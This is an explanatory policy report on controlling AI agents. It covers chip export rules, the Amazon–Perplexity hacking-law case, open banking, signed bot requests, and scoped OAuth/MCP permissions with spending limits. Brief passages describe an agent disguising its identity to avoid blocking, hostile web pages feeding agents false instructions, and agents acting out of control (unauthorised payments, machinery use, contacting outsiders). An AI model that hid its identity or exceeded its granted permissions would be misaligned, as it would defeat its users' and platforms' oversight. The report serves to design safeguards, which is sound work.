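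BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. A 2023 rule requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China. The agency now interprets this to include chips in a third country when a Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

The older rule and the new threshold can apply to different data centres. If a centre with 400 H100s rents 300 of them to one Chinese company, the company uses three quarters of the centre's capacity, but the centre is far below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A centre with 20,000 chips that rents 1,000 to the same company exceeds the threshold, although the company uses only 5 per cent of its capacity.

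Nvidia has reportedly placed its own limit on customers that rent computing power mainly to Chinese firms. Such a policy would make sense for a seller that fears the 50 per cent test.

Self-reporting is awkward for companies that relied on the earlier advice. BIS can reply that its advice concerned cloud services in general, while the 2023 rule concerned a particular kind of hardware. The words "for an entity" can be read that way, but a company could reasonably have missed that reading, especially since BIS was also supporting a bill that would give it power over remote access.

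The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS license remote access directly and penalise violations. Two Republican and two Democratic senators have introduced a Senate version, but the bill had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

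The Act would settle much of the doubt about the agency's authority. It might also reach rentals within the United States. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the Act as covering foreign persons' remote access to anything subject to the export regulations, and chips on American soil are subject to them. Until Congress passes the Act, a data centre operator that challenged the November rule could cite it as evidence that BIS lacked the power. A court might reject that argument, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

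### Why a threshold for training does not control agents

Regulators have often used training computation to decide which AI models to scrutinize. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of models with private weights trained using at least 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The threshold covered only the computation used in training, which shows why training and running a model need different controls.

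At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds). Completing 10^26 operations in that time would therefore take about 32,000 chips. The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, which allows for time spent waiting for data.

Now suppose that a company runs an agent on eight chips for the same 90 days. They complete about 2.5 × 10^22 operations.

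| Chips running for 90 days | Operations completed | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 | About one four-thousandth |
| 757 (the most H100s within the November threshold) | 2.4 × 10^24 | About one forty-second |
| 32,000 | 10^26 | All of it |

An agent running on eight chips would take almost a thousand years to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations. One agent usually needs less computing power than this, because a model running on eight chips can usually serve many users at once. A rule based on the threshold could stop a developer from sending a finished model abroad, but it could not limit how many agents used the model afterwards.

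The November threshold is much lower and works differently. BIS counts the capacity that customers can use, so 757 H100s stay within the limit however long a customer rents them. Training a 10^26 model on them would take more than ten years, so the threshold is a serious obstacle to training at that scale. But the same chips could run 94 copies of the eight-chip agent without a licence under this part of the rule.

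Agents are also easier to spread across data centres than the training of a large model. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so separate data centres that trained it together would probably count as linked, but copies of an agent can work independently. Ten unconnected data centres outside the countries that always need a licence could each rent 757 chips to Chinese companies and run 940 copies in total. They would stay within the rules as long as no Chinese company was the main user of any of the centres.

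A lower threshold would catch more of these agents, but also many harmless users. At eight chips, a regulator would have to deal with university laboratories and small software firms. A provider worried about what agents do would learn more by checking who holds the account and where the agent sends its requests. It can also limit spending and close the account if something goes wrong. These checks still miss models run on privately owned hardware.

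### What the controls achieve and what they cost

The shift to Southeast Asia is the best evidence that sales restrictions have an effect. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent chips abroad if they could easily have bought the same ones at home. But the shift also suggests that the restrictions moved some of the computing power without keeping it from the companies they were meant to exclude. The National Law Review's lawyers give no figures for how much of the region's capacity served Chinese customers, and they think smugglers probably took some of the chips into China.

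It is too early to know whether the November rule will do better. Its success depends on whether data centres can identify the customers behind shell companies and resellers, which is hard even for banks with long experience of customer checks. BIS could test this by comparing sellers' customer records with later discoveries of prohibited users.

Customer checks can also help to exclude a particular kind of dangerous buyer, one whose identity is the problem. They would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, since a provider that checked OpenAI's identity would have found a well-known company and no reason to refuse it.

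The official estimate of the paperwork looks too low. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter could hardly collect a list of remote users in that time, let alone gather evidence about supplies to American customers and arrange a laboratory test. Holland & Knight expect the November rule to create a significant burden for companies throughout the supply chain.

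Small providers may struggle most with that burden. A large cloud company can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of customers, but a data centre with a few hundred chips may have nobody who can trace a customer's ownership through several countries. Because BIS treats an inability to answer much like a refusal, sellers may avoid these smaller buyers. In the five newly controlled countries, local companies also face a licence requirement that their American-owned competitors can avoid.

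Defenders of the rule can reply that a data centre with fewer than 758 H100s cannot exceed the threshold by itself. That should make it much simpler to check, provided it is not linked to others and no Chinese company uses more than half of it. Exempting small providers altogether would be risky, because a determined buyer could divide its order among many of them. A better option might be a standard form that a small data centre could complete once and show to every seller.

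Privacy is a harder problem. A data centre's customers may not want a chip seller to know who they are, especially if the seller also supplies their competitors. Under the November rule, the seller needs enough information about the data centre's checks to show that it did not know of a prohibited use, but it does not always need a full customer list. An independent auditor could examine the list and confirm only that covered companies use less than the threshold. It would be worth asking BIS, before comments close, to accept such a certificate. The January rule leaves less room for this approach, because the exporter must name the remote users to the government.

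The controls may also damage trade. Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based in Israel cannot obtain the "authorised" status that would let contract manufacturers handle their advanced chips without a licence, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Foreign customers might look for suppliers outside American control. In May 2025, BIS tried to discourage one alternative by warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules.

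Some members of Congress want to build part of the control into the hardware through the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main American trade body, objected in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) to compulsory on-chip mechanisms, which it called untested and potentially infeasible, and warned that they could undermine trust in American products. The association has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but foreign buyers might well hesitate over a chip that sends information to another country's government. A mechanism that only confirmed a chip's location would also not address remote access, since a customer in Shanghai can use a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

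## Setting conditions on websites, accounts and data

A data centre operator mostly rents out its own machines, so it can usually decide for itself who can use them. Access to web pages and accounts is more complicated, because the company that stores the information may be only one of several parties with a say over who reads it.

### One reading, several permissions

When the bicycle-repair firm's agent logs in to the firm's bank account, the bank controls the system and the firm controls who sees its account information. But the statement also names the firm's customers and shows what each paid. Data protection law gives these customers rights too, though it does not always require their consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the firm needs a lawful basis for using their data, such as a legitimate interest that the customers' interests do not override. Checking whether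 the firm can afford a server would probably qualify, but letting the agent's vendor keep the names for its own purposes probably would not.

Copyright matters more at the shop. It does not protect prices and part numbers, which are facts, but it does protect the photographs and the fitting guide, and the manufacturer may own the rights to those.

| Who may object | Bank account | Shop's product page | Legal basis |
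|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the site | The bank | The shop | Computer-access law; contract |
| Account holder | The firm | The firm, if the agent logs in | Confidentiality; contract |
| People the data describe | Customers and staff named in payments | Reviewers who gave their names | Data protection law |
| Copyright owner | Usually nobody | The photographer, or the author of the fitting guide | Copyright |

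In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave a non-binding opinion on a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini had copied its articles. According to dpa-AFX's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thought that infringement depends partly on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and partly on whether its answer recognisably reuses the article's wording, so that readers no longer need the original. On that view, an agent would be passing on a fact if it told a mechanic the correct bolt setting, but might infringe if it reproduced the whole fitting guide.

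The user may also object to what the agent's vendor does with the data. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes a claim that Perplexity's Comet browser sent the company the full address of every page a user visited, even when the user had switched off the relevant setting and had not opened the AI assistant. Such addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. The alleged conduct illustrates why consent for an agent to read a page should be separate from consent for its vendor to keep what it reads.

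The main American lawsuit over shopping agents concerns the first two rows of the table. Amazon's customers had agreed to let an agent access their accounts, but the agent did not have Amazon's permission.

### How Amazon and Perplexity fell out

Comet's optional Assistant can carry out tasks in the browser. Suppose the repair firm's owner logs in to Amazon and tells the Assistant to find brake pads. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary of the case by the law firm Cooley, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the owner's computer then sends the requests to Amazon.

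PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, on Perplexity's appeal brief, reports that Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's machines made no direct requests to Amazon.com. According to the brief, the Comet Assistant also cannot log in by itself and needs the user's manual approval for a purchase. Staufer and colleagues, working from public documents, had described Comet as running to the end without stopping for such approval.

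In its cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had earlier agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, but had then changed course. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and complained that it was disguised as Google Chrome. Browsers send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

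Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win its CFAA claim, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity to enter customers' password-protected accounts, whatever the customers had permitted. The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit paused it (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

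### When a platform withdraws its consent

Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social networks together. In 2008 it ran a promotion in which users let its software send invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, but Power switched addresses and carried on.

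The court thought the users' permission might have been enough at first, but after the letter Power also needed Facebook's. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw him out, and his friend's consent does not entitle him to come back.

Under this rule, a platform can end an outsider's authorisation by sending a letter, and a customer cannot restore it. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports Perplexity's complaint that the rule would let any platform shut out outside agents regardless of what users want. Power Ventures did not make every breach of a website's terms a federal offence, though, because the letter in that case mattered as an explicit, individual refusal.

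### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. This was the first federal appeals decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Before considering permission, the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers, and they concluded that the user had.

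The court began with the statute's wording. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Perplexity is a legal person, but the court understood access to mean entering a computer system, and Amazon's servers communicated directly with the user's browser, never with Perplexity's servers.

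This allowed the judges to leave Power Ventures in place without applying it. In that case, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court assumed that Power had accessed the site, and the argument was about whether that access was authorised. Amazon's claim failed on the earlier question of access, so the judges did not have to decide whether a letter from Amazon could override a customer's consent.

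They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. If using the Assistant against Amazon's wishes were hacking, ordinary shoppers might be committing crimes. The California claim failed for much the same reason. California's law defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

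Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges considered this argument weak and abstract. They also found the company's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

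The ruling means only that Perplexity probably did not break two hacking laws. It gives nobody a right of access, so Amazon may still block the Assistant if able to detect it.

### The route the request takes

The decision depends on how Perplexity built its product. The judges did not decide whether a company itself accesses a website when its agent has more autonomy or its servers contact the site directly. A vendor therefore takes on more legal risk if its agent browses from the vendor's own cloud, even when the user's instruction and the result are the same.

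The ruling's distinction is awkward because it gives vendors a reason to run agents in the user's own browser rather than in a cloud browser, which may well be safer. An agent in the user's own browser may be able to reach every account the user has open, whereas a vendor can isolate a cloud browser and give it only one login. A legislature could design a better test, but the court could hardly have done so while interpreting a 1980s statute about entering computers.

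Law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), expects courts to examine closely how each vendor helps its users, and to treat the vendor as the party legally acting once that help passes some undefined point. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As he understood the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through many network addresses. Goldman warns that such a vague threshold will lead to inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

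Other countries' laws may not depend on the same point. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also covers a person who causes a computer to perform a function in order to enable unauthorised access. A British court could therefore ask whether a vendor had knowingly enabled such access, without first finding that the vendor had entered the site.

### Amazon tries again

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

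At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the appeals court's reasoning, since an employee who uses Amazon's site for the company is a person, unlike the Assistant. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can prove that requests from those devices pass through Perplexity's servers before reaching Amazon, the August ruling will help Perplexity much less.

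Amazon could also use contract law, and the Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. But those terms bind Amazon's customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that the provisions on agents address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to the terms. Amazon could close a customer's account or sue the customer, but neither would be good for its business. To sue Perplexity, it would need another legal theory, such as trespass or unfair competition.

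These theories can succeed even when a claim under hacking law fails. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

Meanwhile, Amazon has used technical means to refuse access to Meta's agent, Muse. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon's store from the service. On 20 September Amazon began showing Muse's users a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the Conditions of Use. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine. If that machine is on Meta's servers and contacts Amazon directly, Meta would have a weaker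 defence under the CFAA than Perplexity had.

### The platform's control and the user's choice of helper

Amazon's best argument is about security. A logged-in agent can access order histories and addresses and may be able to spend money. If it presents itself as an ordinary browser, Amazon cannot easily distinguish it from a thief who has taken over the account, or tell whether a hostile web page has fed it false instructions. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replies that Muse keeps them in secure storage, uses them without seeing them and asks the user before taking sensitive actions. Amazon cannot easily check this from outside.

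The platform also pays for the site. Amazon argued that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's automated traffic. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest brake pads skips the sponsored listings that help fund the store. Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

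Perplexity's side can answer that the account belongs to a customer who could lawfully make all of these clicks herself. A person may ask a friend or an employee to shop for her, and the repair firm's owner has no duty to look at Amazon's advertisements. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that its agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". If platforms could choose their customers' software, they could also reserve automated shopping for their own products. Two groups of civil liberties and technology organisations supported Perplexity on appeal, in the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

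Amazon's conduct weakens its argument about consent. Its Buy for Me feature shops at other companies' sites, and Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Yet an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that requiring companies to opt in is standard practice for this kind of service, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Under an opt-out rule, other companies' agents could shop at Amazon until it objected. Amazon did object, so it could still exclude them, but it could not complain that they did not ask first.

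The security argument justifies requiring agents to identify themselves and excluding those that mishandle credentials, but not excluding a safe, identified agent because it ignores advertisements. Whether a shop should be free to exclude such an agent anyway is a question about property and competition. A small shop probably should be, since its customers can go elsewhere. A store that sells almost everything has a weaker case, because its refusal may make an independent agent hardly worth using.

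Goldman sees no easy answer to how far contract terms should be able to keep people off a website. If terms could exclude people too easily, anyone might face legal trouble for not researching the rules of each site they visit. But server operators would lose a power they need against hostile visitors if terms could not exclude people.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would settle part of this dispute by creating a claim to access. "Custodial user agents" would act for users and register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Companies with at least 50 million customers would have to keep an interface open to these agents, but could refuse one on the grounds set out in the draft.

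Suppose the repair firm uses a registered agent to buy brake pads from Amazon. Under present law, Amazon may block the agent because it prefers its own shopping tools. Under the draft, Amazon would have to admit the agent unless one of the permitted grounds applied. The small online shop where the firm usually shops would fall below the threshold and could still refuse.

The threshold spares small businesses the cost of building and protecting an interface. It also applies the duty to businesses whose refusals do the most harm, though customer numbers measure that harm only roughly. For example, a specialist supplier with 100,000 customers may be the only source of a part, while a large retailer may have several close competitors.

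Warner proposed a similar approach in his 2019 ACCESS Act, which never became law. The bill covered social media and other communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. It would have let a user appoint a "custodial third-party agent" to manage an account. The agent would have had to register with the FTC, protect the user's data and avoid harming the user for its own benefit. A platform could have refused an agent that had not registered or that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity.

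How useful such a claim is depends largely on the permitted grounds for refusal. A company that may cite "security" without evidence can refuse almost anyone, while one that must prove harm has already occurred may have to admit dangerous agents before it can refuse them. Amazon's complaints about Muse show why the wording matters. Hiding an agent's identity and mishandling passwords would be good reasons to refuse it, and an outsider can investigate both. A general complaint that agents bypass personalised recommendations should not be enough, because most agents that work for the buyer will do so.

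A company could also comply in name only, with an interface that is slow, leaves out the cheapest sellers or omits delivery dates. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring the interface to offer an agent the same information and functions that the website offers a person, and by publishing how often the interface fails.

### Open banking as a working precedent

European banks already have to give access to outside software that some of them would rather refuse. Before the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), people who wanted a budgeting app often gave it their online banking password. The app then logged in as the customer and copied what appeared on the screen, much as some AI agents do now. PSD2 regulated these services and entitled them to account access. Detailed technical rules have applied since September 2019.

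Imagine that the repair firm is in Germany and wants its agent to read its bank balance:

1. The agent's vendor registers with the financial regulator as an account information service, or works through a company that has already registered. It needs professional indemnity insurance. To start payments as well, it would need full authorisation and at least €50,000 of capital.
2. The firm gives the service explicit consent to read a particular account.
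3. The service identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate.
4. The bank authenticates the firm, normally with two separate proofs such as a password and a phone.
5. The bank must then provide the data. It may not insist on a contract with the service or discriminate against it without an objective reason.

The service is entitled to read a customer's account only if the regulator has authorised it and the customer has consented. The bank can refuse a company that the regulator has not authorised, even if the customer has consented. The service may use the data only for what the customer requested.

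The bank can refuse access if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use. It must normally tell the customer why, report the refusal and its reasons to the regulator at once, and restore access when the problem has ended. The regulator can disagree with the refusal. Under the directive, if a payment service starts a payment that the customer did not authorise, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the service if the service was responsible.

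The United Kingdom adopted the same system before leaving the EU, and the body that runs its open banking standards counted about 15 million users in July 2025. This shows that compulsory access can operate on a large scale without customers handing over their passwords, though it does not prove that a similar scheme would work for shops.

Banks and outside services have argued for years about the quality of the interfaces and who should pay for them. European banks cannot make access conditional on a contract, so in practice the services get basic access for free. American banks have had more freedom to resist this. According to an internal JPMorgan Chase memo that CNBC reported on in July 2025, intermediaries had sent the bank 1.89 billion data requests the previous month, and customers had initiated only 13 per cent of them. The bank wanted to charge for access, so it had an interest in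 making the burden look heavy, but automated services can clearly generate far more traffic than their users would.

The EU rules deal with volume by distinguishing requests the customer is actively making from background updates. A service may normally collect data in the background up to four times a day, and the customer must generally prove their identity again after 180 days. AI agents make the distinction harder to apply. If the repair firm's agent checks the balance at three in the morning before it orders stock, the firm's owner is asleep, but the check is part of a task she requested last week. A regulator would have to decide whether her instruction still counts as an active request.

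Banks are also already licensed and supervised, and their account data is similar enough for standard formats to work. Shops sell different products on different terms, and few have a regulator that could hear an agent's complaint. Open banking covers only payment accounts, so it may not give access to savings accounts or mortgages. Even so, its requirement that access have both a regulator's approval and the customer's consent could work for very large shops.

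### Signs and signatures

Most websites have no statutory duty to admit agents and no contract with the companies that make them, but they can state their conditions in a form that software can read. The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that named crawlers should not access. Webmasters have used it since 1994, and it became a formal standard in 2022. The standard states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. They are requests, and a site needs other means to enforce them.

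Robots.txt suits search engines, which copy many pages on a schedule, better than it suits agents. A shop can use it to tell a crawler to stay out of its checkout pages, but not to tell agents that they may order up to $300 of stock and may not write reviews. Some companies also think that the file does not apply when a person has asked for a particular page. Perplexity, for example, has said that its user-directed fetcher generally ignores robots.txt for this reason.

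| Condition or signal | Can a visitor evade it? | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Yes, by ignoring it | Little by itself in the United States; in the EU it can reserve a copyright owner's rights |
| User-agent string | Yes, by giving a false name | None by itself, but a false name may be evidence of deception |
| Terms of service | Yes, though at some legal risk | Binds those who agreed to them |
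| Signed request | Hard to forge without the private key | Good evidence of who sent the request, but no permission |
| Login or paywall | Only by defeating it or using someone's credentials | The strongest basis for a claim of unauthorised access |

American courts have given robots.txt little force. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had circumvented a technical protection by ignoring the file, because robots.txt is only a request to stay away and does not block visitors. The hiQ decision took a similar approach to public pages. Both decisions give a barrier more weight than a notice, which is easier to understand in light of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held there that a person entitled to use a computer does not break the CFAA merely by using permitted information for an improper purpose.

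In the EU, a notice can have a direct legal effect. EU copyright law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner must make the reservation in a machine-readable way, and robots.txt is one common method. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. But the reservations concern the copying of protected works, so they would not make it unlawful for the repair firm's agent to read a price or place an order.

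Signed requests address a different weakness, which is that any program can claim to be ChatGPT or Chrome. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a working group on a method called Web Bot Auth. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's vendor creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its website.
2. When the agent visits a shop, it uses the private key to sign part of the request, including the shop's address and an expiry time. It also tells the shop where to find the public key.
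3. The shop checks the signature against the public key. If someone has altered the signed part, or reuses it after it has expired, the check fails.
4. The shop then decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it does or turn it away.

The signature shows which vendor's key signed the request, but not that the customer consented, that the agent is following its instructions or that the shop has agreed to the visit. A shop could state in its terms that it admits agents with valid signatures from certain vendors. The signature would then be good evidence that the visit met the shop's conditions. If the shop also blocked all other automated visitors, someone who forged a signature would have bypassed a technical barrier. A court would probably take that more seriously than a breach of robots.txt, though it would still have to decide who had accessed the site.

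Signatures do little to identify an agent whose vendor wants to hide it, since the agent can omit the signature and imitate an ordinary browser. Vendors have a reason to hide their agents as long as identification makes them easier to block. If Perplexity had used the string that Amazon wanted, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant at once. Open banking removes much of this incentive because a service that identifies itself gains a claim to access, and a bank cannot refuse it just for being a competitor. Without waiting for legislation, a shop could encourage honest identification, for example by publicly promising to admit signed agents unless it gives a specific reason for refusing them.

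## Setting conditions on tools

A shop that admits a signed agent must still decide what the agent may do. Reading a price changes nothing, but placing an order commits someone to pay. Conditions on tools should therefore depend on how much damage an action can do and whether anyone can undo it.

### What counts as a tool

A tool can be a payment service, an email account, a code repository (a store for a program's code and its earlier versions) or the software that controls a machine. The bicycle-repair firm might let its agent use all four.

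| Tool | Fairly safe use | Riskier use | A condition that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Look up past payments | Pay someone new | A daily limit and a list of payees |
| Email account | Find a supplier's invoice | Accept a supplier's offer | The agent writes a draft and a person sends it |
| Code repository | Read the stock-keeping program | Change the version the firm is using | A person accepts each change |
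| Powder-coating oven | Read the temperature | Start heating | A maximum temperature built into the oven |

The firm can restore an old version of its program and may get a refund for a wrong payment, but it cannot unsend an email or repair a burnt bicycle frame. A physical cut-out on the oven works even if every software check fails.

These risks also concern the US government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published on 16 October 2026. Its examples of agents going out of control include operating machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

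### One tool call, step by step

OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program receives a token, usually with an expiry time, and the token's scope defines what the program may do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current version dates from 28 July 2026, bases its access rules on OAuth. Anthropic reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. That suggests wide use, though one developer's systems may download the same kit many times.

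An MCP client is the program that sends the agent's requests, and an MCP server receives them on behalf of the tool. An authorisation server deals with the user and issues tokens. Different organisations may run each of these, as Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out. Suppose that the repair firm's agent wants to pay for brake pads through a payment service. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the call goes roughly as follows:

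1. The client sends its request without a token. The server rejects it with error code 401 and tells the client where to find the authorisation server. It should also state which scopes the request needs.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server, preferably by giving a web address that holds a description of the client.
3. The client opens a browser window, where the firm's owner signs in and agrees to the scopes. This is the step at which she delegates.
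4. The authorisation server returns a code, which the client exchanges for a token. The client must name the server where it will use the token. It also sends a secret it created earlier, so that a thief who has only the code cannot use it.
5. The client repeats its request with the token. The server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, that it was meant for this server, and that its scope covers the payment.
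6. The server makes the payment, and the payment service logs it.

If the token's scope is too narrow, the server should return a 403 error and list the scopes the request needs. The client can then ask the owner for a broader token, a process known in MCP as step-up authorisation.

The description in step 2 identifies the software, which thousands of other firms may also use, so a useful log also has to record which agent acted, who approved its access, what it paid and when. The agent should not be able to edit this log, because an investigator may need it as evidence against the agent's account.

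Tying each token to one server prevents that server from misusing it at another. Suppose the agent gives the shop a token for placing orders, and the shop forwards it to the payment service. If the payment service accepted the token, the shop could spend the firm's money without the firm's consent. Engineers would call the payment service a "confused deputy", because the shop had tricked it into using its powers for the wrong party. According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), the July version made the fixes for such failures mandatory.

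However, authorisation is optional in MCP. A client that runs a tool's server on the same computer does not normally follow these steps, and the server takes its credentials from the computer's settings instead. A firm that buys a tool with "MCP support" should therefore ask whether the tool checks tokens.

### A limit of $500 a day with two suppliers

A scope is often a short label such as "files:read", which has no room for a sum of money or a supplier's name. An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions. The repair firm's permission might contain these terms, with invented suppliers:

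- The firm's purchasing agent may make payments through one payment service.
- It may pay Northside Parts and Harbour Tyres, and nobody else.
- It may spend up to $500 a day in total.
- Each token lasts an hour, and the permission ends on 31 December.

When a token expires, the client can obtain another with a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that saves asking the owner again. On a busy Monday, the payment service might handle the agent's requests like this:

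| Time | Request | Already spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $180 to Northside for brake pads | $0 | Paid |
| 10:30 | $250 to Harbour for tyres | $180 | Paid |
| 11:00 | $40 to Valley Bikes for cables | $430 | Refused, because Valley is not on the list |
| 13:00 | $90 to Northside for chains | $430 | Refused, because the total would reach $520 |
| 13:05 | $70 to Northside for fewer chains | $430 | Paid, bringing the total to $500 |
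| 15:00 | $5 to Harbour for valves | $500 | Refused, because nothing is left |

The payment service must count spending against the permission, not each token. If the count restarted with every hourly token, the agent could spend $12,000 a day. The service must also set the money aside as soon as it approves a request. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could each request $300 at the same moment, and both payments might go through.

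These terms would have stopped the agent from paying $900 for a server, because the cloud provider is not on the list. But the agent could still buy $900 worth of brake pads that fit none of the firm's bicycles, by paying $500 on Monday and $400 on Tuesday. It could also spend $15,000 in a 30-day month, or $1,000 within a few minutes around midnight. A monthly limit would curb slow overspending, and a limit over any 24 hours would prevent the agent from spending two days' allowance within minutes.

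Someone who stole the token could pay only Northside and Harbour, but might have the parts delivered to a different address. The firm could prevent this by including its own address in the permission, if the payment service can check it.

The limit also applies only to payments. If Northside sells on credit, the agent could order $5,000 of stock by email without using the payment service, and the firm might owe the full amount. To control its total spending, the firm has to limit every tool the agent can use to make a contract.

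### Separate identities and narrow scopes

If the owner gives the agent her own password to avoid this work, the agent can do anything she can. NIST advises giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and privileges, linked to the person or system that operates it. The firm can then disable the agent without locking the owner out.

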